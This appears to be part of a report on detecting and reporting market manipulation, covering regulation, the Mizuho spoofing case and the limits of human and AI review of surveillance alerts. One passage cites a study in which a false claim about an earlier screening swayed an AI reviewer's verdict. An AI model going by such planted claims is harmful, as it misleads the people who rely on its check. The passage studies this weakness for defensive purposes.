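The FCA has also found that some firms' procedures are no clearer than the regulation. Its *Market Watch 69* (2022) reports that some firms told analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what the signs were or which information to use, and that analysts then closed alerts they should have escalated. Other firms escalated possible insider dealing only if they found an obvious link between the customer and the company. The FCA responded that the absence of a link is not necessarily enough to close an alert. Closing a spoofing alert because the trader made little money that day would be an equivalent mistake.

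Some firms left detection to the sales and trading staff. The FCA was concerned that these staff might let a customer know that the firm could report a trade, and that their pay may depend on the customer's business.

### When suspicion must become a report

A firm must send a STOR once it has a reasonable suspicion that an order or trade could be market abuse. The law sets no minimum probability. In the invented market, the 14% chance of abuse after one review of an alert might well be enough, because the firm only has to suspect that the order or trade "could" be abuse. But the suspicion must rest on facts, not speculation, so a score from a model that nobody can explain would be a weak basis for a report, even if it implied a high probability of abuse.

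The firm must then report without delay. It may not wait to see whether the trader repeats the behaviour, or hold reports to send in a batch. If later events make an old trade look suspicious, the firm can still report it but must explain the delay. It must also pass on any relevant information it discovers after reporting.

A firm may not tell the person concerned that it has sent a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) or intends to. It also may not ask questions that would reveal this, even if it needs the answers to complete the form. The form has fields for a good deal of personal information, including date of birth, address, employer and account numbers, so that investigators don't have to request it later.

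Every firm that handled the order has to make its own assessment. If a customer's order passes through two brokers to an exchange, three organisations may report the same conduct.

### Crypto-assets

Article 92 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) similarly requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes crypto transactions to have systems to prevent and detect market abuse, and to report any reasonable suspicion of it without delay. The more detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2025 closely follow those for securities.

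MiCA's reporting duty also covers the workings of the blockchain, such as how its computers agree on which transactions to record. Someone who runs one of these computers and sees a large purchase waiting may be able to place their own purchase ahead of it. An exchange's order book might not show this, so a detector built for share trading could miss it. The UK was slower to legislate, and the FCA consulted on a market-abuse regime for crypto-assets in December 2025, with final rules planned for 2026.

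### The United States

US rules for futures exchanges are more specific about the surveillance software than about the person who reviews its alerts. A CFTC regulation, 17 CFR 38.156, requires an exchange to have an automated system that processes each day's orders and trades within 24 hours after the trading day ends. The system must be able to flag particular patterns and anomalies, compare trading statistics, calculate gains and losses, and reconstruct the sequence of events.

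Neighbouring rules provide for human review. The exchange needs enough compliance staff, and they must open an investigation when they have a reasonable basis for finding that somebody may have broken a rule. They normally have 12 months to finish it. They must write a report explaining the investigation even if they find no violation, but an alert that an analyst dismisses before an investigation opens doesn't need one. If the case goes to a disciplinary panel, compliance staff may not sit on it.

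US brokers have no exact equivalent of the STOR. They file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's financial-crime unit when they suspect that transactions of at least $5,000 involve illegal activity, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts behind the suspicion. They are not allowed to tell the customer about these reports either.

At FINRA, an analyst who can't explain an alert can demand records and testimony from member firms and their staff. If the enforcement department wants to bring charges, it usually first gives the firm or person a chance to argue against them. A separate office then has to authorise the complaint. A professional hearing officer hears the case, usually with two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and a firm or person who loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

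FINRA's enforcement staff must prove that a violation is more likely than not. The same standard applies when the SEC or the CFTC brings a civil case, while a criminal conviction, such as Michael Coscia's, requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The SEC can no longer use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the defendant has a right to a jury. An alert doesn't shift the burden of proof in any of these proceedings, so the side bringing the case must prove the trading and its purpose with other evidence.

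### Do data-protection and AI laws reach alerts?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An alert that only puts a case in an analyst's queue has no such effect, so Article 22 doesn't normally apply. It would probably apply if software closed the customer's account because of the alert.

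It is harder to say whether a decision is automated when an analyst approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a manipulation score could count as the decision if a broker's staff closed accounts whenever the score was high and rarely looked further. The ruling concerned lending, so applying it to market manipulation is an inference, though a natural one.

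Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something such a law might authorise. But the market-abuse rules authorise monitoring and reporting, and they require human analysis, so they are a weak basis for closing an account without human review. A customer whose broker relies on contract or consent can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Only individuals have rights under Article 22, so a market-making firm could not use it.

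The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK. It permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention. It treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which is a useful test of whether the two-minute review counts as human involvement.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on AI systems in its list of high-risk uses. The list doesn't include trade surveillance by brokers and exchanges, and its entry on credit scoring expressly leaves out fraud detection. Simple hand-written rules, such as the spoofing rule described earlier, generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A bank's model for monitoring its own traders might still count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A securities regulator's model might also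 count when used in a criminal investigation, because the list covers some tools for evaluating evidence and profiling suspects. The Act also bans predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, but a detector that scores orders somebody has already placed doesn't make that kind of prediction.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the spoofing rule produces an alert about a customer of a London broker. Fourteen times in one morning, he posted buy orders for 60,000 shares in a mid-sized company, sold 5,000 shares, and cancelled the buy orders within a second. If the buy orders raised his sale price by a penny a share each time, he gained £700.

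The table shows one reasonable way to organise the steps. The law fixes only some of them, and firms arrange the early ones differently.

| Step | Question | Who may close the case | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated enrichment | Is this a duplicate or a data error? | Software, on conditions that staff have tested | Data used, and the reason for any closure |
| First analyst | Does an ordinary explanation fit? | The analyst | What the analyst checked and found |
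| Specialist | Is there a reasonable suspicion? | The specialist, if a colleague agrees | Evidence for and against |
| Trader's explanation, where safe | Do documents from the time support it? | The specialist | Question, answer and documents |
| Report | Does the compliance officer share the suspicion? | The compliance officer | The STOR, or the reasons for not sending one |
| Investigator | Could the regulator prove manipulation? | A senior enforcement official | All the evidence, including any that helps the trader |
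| Independent decision-maker | Has the regulator proved it? | The committee or tribunal | A decision with reasons |

Before anyone reads the alert, the software adds news, the prices of related instruments and the customer's trading history. These show that a stock-index future fell just before two of the 14 cancellations but was flat before the other 12. They also show that the customer placed 310 sets of large orders in this share over the past three months, and that only one set traded, even in part.

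The first analyst replays the order book and sets aside the two of the 14 cancellations that followed a fall in the index, since an honest buyer might also have withdrawn then. There was no news about the company. The customer is a private individual, not a market maker, so he had no need to keep replacing his prices. The analyst could have closed the alert if all the cancellations had followed falls in the index, but she passes it on because 12 remain unexplained.

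The rule flags only occasions when the customer sold shares while his large buy orders were open, so everything it flags will look like spoofing. The specialist therefore starts by retrieving all 310 sets of large orders, and finds 20 with no sale on the other side. If the customer had really wanted to buy, he would probably have left some of those 20 in the market for a while, but he cancelled all of them within a second. The specialist concludes that the suspicion is reasonable.

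This selection problem arose in the Upper Tribunal case *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), which concerned three traders of Italian government-bond futures at the London arm of the Japanese bank Mizuho. The FCA relied on 233 occasions in June and July 2016 when the traders displayed orders for at least 200 contracts on one side of the book and smaller orders on the other. The defence pointed to 34 large orders with no small order opposite. Clifford Chance's *Upper Tribunal decision in Urra, Lopez & Sheth v FCA* (2025) reports that the defence compared the FCA to a Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The Tribunal accepted that the 34 orders gave the traders some support but found that other evidence heavily outweighed them.

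Comparisons with other traders are less open to the sharpshooter objection. According to the FCA, 1.5% of the Mizuho traders' large orders were at least partly filled, compared with 72% of other participants' large orders. Their desk accounted for less than 0.43% of all trading in the contract but 23% of the volume of large orders.

### Asking the trader

In the invented case, the broker doesn't question the customer because it already has a reasonable suspicion, and a question could reveal that a report is coming. The first analyst could have asked before anyone had formed a suspicion, provided that the broker routinely asks customers about unusual orders and the question gave nothing away.

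This secrecy protects the investigation, since a manipulator with a day's warning could delete messages and move money. But it also means that an honest trader who could clear the matter up with a single document may never get the chance to do so before his name and date of birth go to the regulator. On balance the rule is right for private customers whom the broker hardly knows. For a market maker whose trading sets off alerts every week, it would be better to get a general explanation of its strategy in advance and keep it on file.

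Firms have more freedom with their own employees, whom they may want to investigate for disciplinary reasons. But the FCA warns that the STOR may be due before an internal investigation ends, and the employee still mustn't learn of the STOR.

Traders' explanations need to be checked against their trading. Two of the Mizuho traders said they placed large orders to gain information, because their small desk saw only part of what clients were doing. If a client had secretly split a big bond order among several banks, one of those banks might need to hedge so urgently that it would take a large futures order even at a poor price. The third trader said he was hedging in advance of orders he expected from clients.

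The Tribunal rejected both accounts. The traders usually withdrew the large orders within seconds, often immediately after the small order had traded, which left almost no time to discover anything. Nobody had written down the strategy or anything learned from it. None of the third trader's 88 large orders traded, and he placed many late in the day, when he could hardly expect new client requests.

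Clifford Chance concludes that either explanation could succeed in another case. It suggests checking whether the desk had approved a written strategy, whether the orders stayed long enough for somebody to trade with them, and whether notes made at the time record what the trader learned. A trader who claims to have been hedging in advance should be able to point to a client order that was likely to arrive soon. These are good tests, though they favour large firms with formal procedures. Keeping no notes doesn't make a private trader more likely to be a spoofer. Linklaters, another law firm, thinks the decision may affect how individual traders record their strategies. If so, notes will also become easier to fake, and an analyst should give more weight to how long the orders stood.

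### The regulator's investigation

The broker's compliance officer agrees with the specialist and sends a STOR the same day. It lists the 12 unexplained episodes, describes the two that the analyst set aside, and includes the figures for the 310 sets of orders.

The regulator can obtain evidence that the broker could not. For example, records from a second broker might show that the customer owed 60,000 shares there and was trying to buy them back on the same mornings. His large buy orders might then have been genuine, although he would still have to explain the sales. In the invented case, the investigator finds no such position, but she does find a message in which the customer told a friend that other people always follow a big buy order. She then interviews him, which gives him his first chance to explain himself.

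FCA staff first sort each STOR, aiming to finish within 30 days. They either close it or open a preliminary review to collect more information, and they may also pass it to a regulator abroad. The average time from receipt to the end of any review was 122 days in 2022, 57 days in 2023 and 80 days in 2024, according to the FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). The FCA then decides whether to appoint investigators. An investigation can end in closure, a settlement, a prosecution or a contested case before the FCA's Regulatory Decisions Committee.

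### Why the investigator doesn't decide

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act requires the FCA to include someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence when it decides on a penalty. In contested cases, the Regulatory Decisions Committee fills this role, and most of its members come from outside the FCA's staff. The accused sees the case and can respond before the committee decides. They can then take the matter to the Upper Tribunal, which hears the evidence afresh. If they do, the FCA must wait for the outcome before it imposes the penalty.

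An investigator who has spent two years on a case has chosen which episodes to include and which explanations to disbelieve. Even if she is honest, she may find it hard to see what would look odd to a newcomer. The CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW rested for five years on a legal theory that the judge then rejected as circular. Separating investigation from judgment gives somebody a chance to find such a mistake, though in DRW's case this happened only at the end.

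The question that decides a penalty can also differ from the one the software tested. EU and UK law don't require the regulator to prove that a trader meant to manipulate the market, but whether an order gave a false signal may depend on whether the trader wanted it to be filled. The Upper Tribunal quoted an example from an earlier judgment by Andrew Baker. One seller offers shares at £10, finds no buyer and withdraws because he won't accept less. Another offers at £10 only to push the price down, and then withdraws. Their orders look identical, but only the second is guilty. Baker added that repeatedly placing, cancelling and replacing orders does not in itself establish spoofing.

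In the Mizuho case, the independent stages changed the penalties but not the finding. In October 2022 the committee decided to ban all three traders and fine them £595,500 in total. In July 2025 the Tribunal upheld the bans but lowered two of the three fines, cutting the total to £381,000. The FCA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

All this care meant that the Tribunal's decision came nine years after the trades, and the traders complained that information that might have supported them no longer existed. Delay is worse for innocent traders than for guilty ones in this respect, because the order records that raise suspicion survive, while the chat messages and client requests that might explain them often don't. The first analyst can reduce the damage by preserving that material as soon as a case looks serious.

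A broker's decision to drop a customer has no such separation. In a 2025 speech, Chambers (2025), one of the FCA's two heads of enforcement, told firms not to be afraid of ending an entire corporate relationship that doesn't fit their risk profile. That advice makes sense for a broker that keeps seeing suspicious trades from the same source. But the same compliance team may raise the suspicion, judge it and close the account, and the customer may never learn why. A second person who has not worked on the case should at least read the file first. (Temporary freezes and bans by regulators follow different rules, which a later section covers.)

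### Using closed cases to recalibrate

The 2016 regulation gives two reasons for keeping records of suspicions that led to no further action. The records help a firm refine its surveillance, and they can reveal repeated conduct that looks suspicious only as a whole. If five analysts each close an alert on the same customer as a one-off, a sixth analyst should be able to see all five alerts.

An analyst's reason for closing an alert is more useful for recalibration than the closure alone. Suppose a team closes 400 spoofing alerts in three months, 150 of them because the index had moved just before the cancellation. The team could add a condition that suppresses such alerts, but it should first test the condition on the alerts that led to STORs. If it would have suppressed two of 20, somebody needs to look at those two closely, because a spoofer can deliberately cancel just after the index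 moves.

Alerts that an analyst closed for lack of evidence or because data was missing should not count as honest trading in this exercise. Those closed for missing data call for a repair to the data feed. In 2026 the FCA was still finding firms with incomplete feeds, badly calibrated alerts and weak testing of their surveillance models. The next section covers how often analysts' own decisions are right.

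### How the numbers narrow in the UK

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 (82%) concerned insider dealing and 679 concerned manipulation. Manipulation accounted for 13% of the reports on shares but 87% of those on commodities. Of the year's 163 reports of commodity manipulation, 43 came in November, and one event or one firm could have caused that jump.

| Stage | Number | Date or period |
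|---|---|---|
| STORs received | 3,806 | 2025 |
| Preliminary reviews open | 71 | 30 September 2025 |
| New market-abuse operations | 3 | Year to March 2026 |
| Market-abuse operations open | 22 | 31 March 2026 |
| People fined for market abuse | 12 | Year to March 2026 |

The FCA calls a formal investigation an operation, and one operation can cover several people and firms. Twelve people paid a total of £1.77 million in fines, according to the FCA's annual summary, and courts also jailed two people for insider dealing and money laundering. The published totals for operations and fines don't separate manipulation from insider dealing.

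The rows don't follow the same cases, since the people fined in one year may have traded many years before, as the Mizuho traders did. Dividing 12 by 3,806 gives 0.3%, but that isn't the share of reports that are right. The FCA warns against drawing conclusions from the raw numbers of alerts, STORs and enforcement cases.

Older figures do follow one group of reports. Between 1 March and 16 July 2020, the FCA received 1,262 STORs and finished sorting 979 of them, according to its freedom-of-information reply (FCA, 2020). It took no further action on 486, passed 388 to regulators abroad and opened preliminary reviews of 105. By then it had finished only 13 of the reviews, and four of those led to investigations. Those 13 may be unusual because they were the quickest to finish.

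About 40% of the sorted reports therefore went to another country, where any penalty would not appear in the FCA's figures. Others end in something milder than a penalty. Chambers described cases in which the FCA told an employer about an employee's trading and the employer dismissed the employee. Dozens of STORs can also belong to a single case.

A firm can be legally right to report an honest trader. If a 25% chance of manipulation were enough for reasonable suspicion, and every report were exactly that strong, three-quarters of the reports would concern innocent trading, but each firm would have done what the law requires. A STOR that leads to no penalty is therefore not automatically a false positive, and the firm shouldn't label it as one when it retrains its software.

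Penalties also come too late to help much with calibration. Between March 2023 and February 2026 the FCA opened 37 operations, on all subjects, that might lead to criminal or civil court action. By the end of that period 33 were still open and the other four had closed without a penalty or other action, according to the FCA's *Information on civil and criminal investigations* (2026). A broker that waited for such results before adjusting a threshold would probably have replaced the software by then.

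## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers correct only some of a machine's mistakes, and they correct fewer when doing so takes extra effort. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on trade-surveillance analysts, so the best evidence comes from payment fraud. Three professional fraud analysts turned away fewer honest customers when they could see a risk score, but they missed about half of the fraud with or without the score.

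### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. An analyst might escalate a case against an honest market maker mainly because the alert has a score of 0.97, or study only the account that the software highlighted and miss a linked account that did the selling.

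In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias in terms of attention. According to the summary of their work in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are most likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about. An analyst with forty alerts waiting may be in that position, although *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists, notes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

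Effort also affects whether people correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Surveillance software can easily make disagreeing more work than agreeing, for example by letting an analyst accept a recommended closure with one click but requiring a written page to escalate the case.

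Alert fatigue is reviewers' loss of attention as false alerts accumulate. In the invented market used earlier, 90 of 10,089 alerts were true. An analyst who reviews 16 alerts a day would see a true one about every seven working days, and she would be right 99% of the time if she closed every alert without reading it. She has little reason to keep reviewing carefully because doing so almost never changes the result.

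Alert fatigue makes people distrust alerts, and automation bias makes them accept the software's judgments too readily. The same analyst may dismiss alerts as noise and also accept, without checking, the software's recommendation to close them.

Most of the evidence for alert fatigue in trade surveillance comes from surveys. In one reported by Markets Media's *Compliance in Focus*, 32% of respondents named order-book manipulation as the area with the most false positives, and 39% said its alerts took the longest to investigate. These are opinions about workload, not measurements of how reviewers' attention changed over a day or a month. In cybersecurity, where teams have the same complaint, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 40 students and practitioners as future work.

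Automation bias is better studied, though experts seem less prone to it than the main results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies that gave experts their usual kind of task, which included all four that found no bias.

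However, expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from the machine's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The clinicians were judging written cases, so their mistakes harmed nobody.

### What fraud analysts did with a risk score

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the most realistic experiment on alert review, which took place at a large online retailer. The experiment used the retailer's own fraud model, which scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer approves purchases below 500 automatically, rejects those above 617, and sends those in between to analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 of these uncertain purchases under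 each of seven conditions. About 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds rejected | Honest purchases rejected | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 2.6–3.2% | 58–67 seconds |
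| Data, score and randomly chosen factors | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant factors | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 seconds |

The analysts rejected about 19 of every 100 honest purchases without the score and 12 with it. Even with the score, 58% of the purchases they rejected were honest. The retailer's losses hardly changed, because missed frauds cost the retailer far more than wrongly refused sales, and the analysts missed as many frauds with the score as without it.

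The fall in escalations is more worrying, because a senior analyst can contact the customer and gather new evidence. The fall also seems to explain most of the time saved. The researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation, so cutting the rate from 5.9% to 2.2% would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

These averages don't show what the analysts did when the score was wrong, which is what a test of automation bias most needs to measure. Every score came from the uncertain middle of the range, so no analyst saw a score that was both confident and wrong. The analysts also worked first without the score and then with it, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

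An earlier experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts had the opposite result. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy fell from 62% with the data alone to 51% when the analysts also saw the score, though the fall was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The researchers had also selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The analysts still approved about three-quarters of the purchases, presumably because they expected the usual low rate of fraud. The 2022 result is more useful because its fraud rate was the real one. Testing surveillance analysts on a batch in which half of the cases are manipulation could produce similarly misleading results.

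Neither result transfers directly to trade surveillance. A fraud analyst decides in about a minute, but an order-book alert may take half an hour to review. Fraud analysts can learn from their mistakes because many payment frauds come to light when the card's owner disputes the charge, but a surveillance analyst who closes a true spoofing alert may never learn of the error. If the share of true alerts is closer to 1% than 15%, fatigue is likely to be a bigger problem than these experiments could detect.

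### Explanations and confidence

The 2022 experiment used SHAP and two similar methods to explain the score by listing the six factors that had affected it most. None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions by any measure the researchers used, and the explanations generally slowed the analysts down. But the analysts felt better informed, and said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

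The irrelevant factors included the last two digits of the customer's internet address. The analysts gave these explanations low ratings, yet they didn't escalate more cases. They also rejected fewer frauds with every type of explanation, real or fake, than with the score alone. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, and for the real explanations the difference could easily be due to chance.

Studies of other tasks mostly agree. In Jabbour's study, pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not remove the harm from its biased advice. ScienceBlog reports an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga in which people could override an AI that guessed from online biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Explanations did not make their decisions better or fairer.

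In *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA tested how well consumers spotted errors in automated credit decisions and found that the effect of an explanation depended on the kind of error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. The test involved consumers rather than analysts, but a compliance team could run the same test on its own screens.

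*Trusting the Tool* cites one exception, research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the machine's answer was easy compared with solving the task from scratch. Some surveillance explanations are easy to check in this way. An analyst can check the statement "the index was flat before 12 of the 14 cancellations" against a chart in a minute, but a percentage breakdown of a score gives her nothing comparable to check.

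### Learning to defer

Reviewers differ in skill, and their time is limited. In learning to defer, a model estimates how likely the software and each reviewer are to be wrong about a particular alert, and then decides who should handle it. Let C be the harm of acting against an innocent trader and B the benefit of acting against a guilty one, as before. If decision-maker j handles alert i, the expected cost is

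C × P(i is honest and j upholds it) + B × P(i is manipulation and j dismisses it).

The program assigns each alert to exactly one decision-maker and gives nobody more alerts than they have time for. Within those limits, it picks the assignment with the lowest total cost.

Suppose two analysts each have time for one more alert today, and all errors cost the same. Ana misjudges 10% of spoofing alerts and 5% of closing-price alerts, while Ben misjudges 12% and 25%. Ana is better at both, but she should take the closing-price alert and leave the spoofing alert to Ben. That gives 0.17 errors on average, compared with 0.35 the other way round. If a third alert is an obvious duplicate, of a kind the software gets wrong 2% of the time, neither analyst needs to see it.

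Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested such a system on fraud alerts for synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts. In one typical scenario, the errors cost the following amounts per 100 alerts, where 1 is the cost of one missed fraud.

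| Who decided | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Classifier and analysts, random assignment | 4.0 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 |
| New method | 3.40 |

Across six scenarios, the new method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranged from 1% to 19%. The 1% result was inconclusive, and in that scenario the program's predictions of which analysts would be wrong were worse than guessing.

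*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* used simulated analysts, which limits what its results can show. The researchers simulated them by adding errors to the true answers, based on the features of each case. The paper therefore tests whether a program can learn artificial patterns of error, and real people may be less predictable. The same group had earlier published *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and Leitão, 2023), a larger dataset with 50 simulated analysts, because no public data existed for testing these methods on financial fraud.

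The weight given to each kind of error would also have to change before anyone used the method to restrict traders. In the scenario above, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counted as about one-eighteenth as bad as accepting a fraudster. With those weights, the simulated analysts rejected 34% of the alerted applications, and nearly three-quarters of the people they rejected were honest. In this report's earlier account-freeze example, harming an innocent trader counted twice as much as catching a guilty one, so a system tuned to the fraud scenario would freeze far too many accounts.

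Another obstacle is that the program needs data on which past decisions were wrong. Confirmed cases of manipulation are scarce, so a firm might use the majority view of its analysts instead. The program would then favour reviewers who agree with their colleagues, even when those colleagues are wrong.

Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by assuming that a reviewer's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls with each case. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The program sends fewer cases to a tired reviewer, and it performed better than methods that ignored fatigue. But the fatigue was simulated, and the tasks involved sorting images. The model also assumes that a night's rest restores the reviewer. Rest may relieve tiredness,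 but it probably doesn't change a belief, built up over months, that alerts are always false.

### Language models that summarise, rank or close alerts

Companies have used language models in alert review since at least 2023, and most published results concern speed. Nasdaq reported a 33% reduction in investigation time in its own tests, according to Payment Expert (2024). A-Team Insight reports that the vendor of Compliance CoPilot, which ranks trade alerts and recommends how to resolve them, promises up to 90% less manual review. Neither figure shows whether analysts made better decisions, because accepting every recommendation unread would also save a lot of time.

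The London Stock Exchange Group built a tool that judges whether a news item was likely to move a share's price. This helps an analyst decide whether somebody who traded beforehand may have had inside information. AWS News' *How London Stock Exchange Group is detecting market abuse* (2025) reports that the tool, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model long since surpassed, was 100% precise in identifying news that was not price-sensitive. This means that none of the items it dismissed in the test were price-sensitive, which is important because an analyst might close an alert based on such a label. But a tool can reach 100% precision by dismissing only the most obvious items, and the test did not include analysts.

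More detailed figures exist for money laundering. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, required a language model to cite evidence for its statements and checked whether its decisions changed when key facts did. The system had an F1 score of 0.62 on deciding which alerts to escalate. F1 combines precision and recall, so a system with 62% of each would get the same score. The system scored 0.98 for valid citations, 0.88 for how well the evidence supported its statements, and 0.76 for whether its explanations matched what drove its decisions. Because the citations were much more reliable than the decisions, a compliance manager who judged the system by its well-referenced reports would overestimate it.

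Some products now close alerts themselves. A-Team Insight's *Insights from the Mills Review for Wholesale Surveillance* describes an agent from the vendor Shield that reads employees' messages. In one example, the phrase "tweak the contract" triggered an alert on a conversation about a kitchen renovation. The agent can close such a case and record the reason, and reviewers can reopen it or check a random sample. This use is sensible because the innocent explanation is in the messages the agent reads. Spoofing alerts are harder to resolve because the explanation may be in another market or at another broker.

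*Insights from the Mills Review* points out that letting an agent close an alert gives it more authority than letting it summarise one, even if the same model does both. An analyst who reads a bad summary may still notice the mistake, but a wrongly closed alert may never reach anyone unless it falls in the review sample.

Developers often add a second model to challenge the first. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for cybersecurity alerts in which one agent proposes whether an alert is true or false and must cite entries in an evidence log. The proposal then goes through a challenge stage. The system also separates evidence of innocence from a search that found nothing. That distinction is essential in trade surveillance, because "no news found" may only mean that the news feed was down.

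But a second model isn't necessarily independent of the first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about an earlier screening could change an AI reviewer's verdict, even when the reviewer could inspect the evidence itself. A checking model told that "the first screening found spoofing" may repeat that finding even if it was wrong. An obvious precaution is to give the checking model the order records without the first screening's conclusion.

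### Why reading the summary is not an independent check

A language model might describe the honest market maker from the earlier example this way: "Sixty times in one day, the firm displayed buy orders for 4,500 shares, sold shares while they stood, and cancelled them within 0.3 seconds." This summary is accurate, but it leaves out that a stock-index future fell just before each cancellation. Any competent analyst who reads only the summary will suspect spoofing.

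When a summary omits the innocent explanation, the analyst's agreement adds no evidence, because she would have agreed whether the firm was guilty or innocent. A second judgement makes the case look stronger, but it rests on the same selection of facts as the first. If summaries omitted the innocent explanation in a fifth of the invented market's false alerts, and the analyst upheld all of those, precision after her review would be about 3% instead of 14%.

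Checking a summary's citations can confirm that its statements are true, but not that it is complete. To check for omissions, the analyst has to look at something the summary's author did not select. She could replay the order book, pull the firm's trading on a day without an alert, or look up related prices herself. This uses up much of the time that the summary saved. Reading the summary is probably enough when she is about to close an alert as a duplicate, but it isn't enough before anyone restricts an account.

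The same reasoning applies to a tool that only ranks alerts. However carefully an analyst reviews the alerts at the top of the list, she has no influence over the ones she never reaches.

### What regulators report about their own reviews

FINRA's chief executive, Cook, writes that keeping a "human-in-the loop" is part of its controls on generative AI, which it uses, for example, to summarise investor complaints. As noted earlier, FINRA's managers said in 2022 that staff reviewed all the output of its deep-learning surveillance models. Neither account covers how often staff disagree with the software.

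The journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia report that India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires officials to review and adjust the output of its AI systems so that decisions comply with the rules and can survive a legal challenge. They also report that early versions of its in-house tool, Sudarshan, had trouble with language models that invented facts, so there is good reason for the review. But officials can make a decision legally robust without looking for an innocent explanation, and so leave the original mistake in place. SEBI opened a case against a JPMorgan unit six days after its systems flagged the trading, and an AI-generated alert was among the grounds. Nothing public shows what the officials checked in those six days.

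The UK's FCA is moving towards more automation. Its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, alongside its supervisors' judgement. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI*, the agent is to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions, which would free supervisors for more complex work. *AI for growth*, an earlier FCA speech, said that staff supply the judgement while AI extracts and combines facts. But the two roles are not fully separate, because choosing which facts to extract already shapes the judgement.

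In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, issued final guidance on AI for banks and other financial firms. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the guidance recommends that firms define when an AI agent must ask for human approval, depending on the risk of each use. Any reasonable policy would surely require approval for closing an account. The guidance, as reported, leaves open how a firm would check whether reviewers consider a request before approving it.

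### Four ways to keep reviewers independent

The best-supported remedy is to have the analyst record a judgement before she sees the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. The order may matter less for accuracy. In a 2026 randomised medical trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The fraud analysts rejected more legitimate purchases when they had no score at all, so the analyst should still see the score after recording her judgement and be free to change her mind.

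An analyst can't review an alert completely blind, because she knows that something triggered it, but that is a weak hint when only 1% of alerts are true. The score, the suggested outcome and the generated summary are stronger hints, and the software can hide them until she has entered a provisional view. Colleagues' opinions, which come later in the process, are the strongest hint, so a specialist should read the evidence before the first analyst's conclusion.

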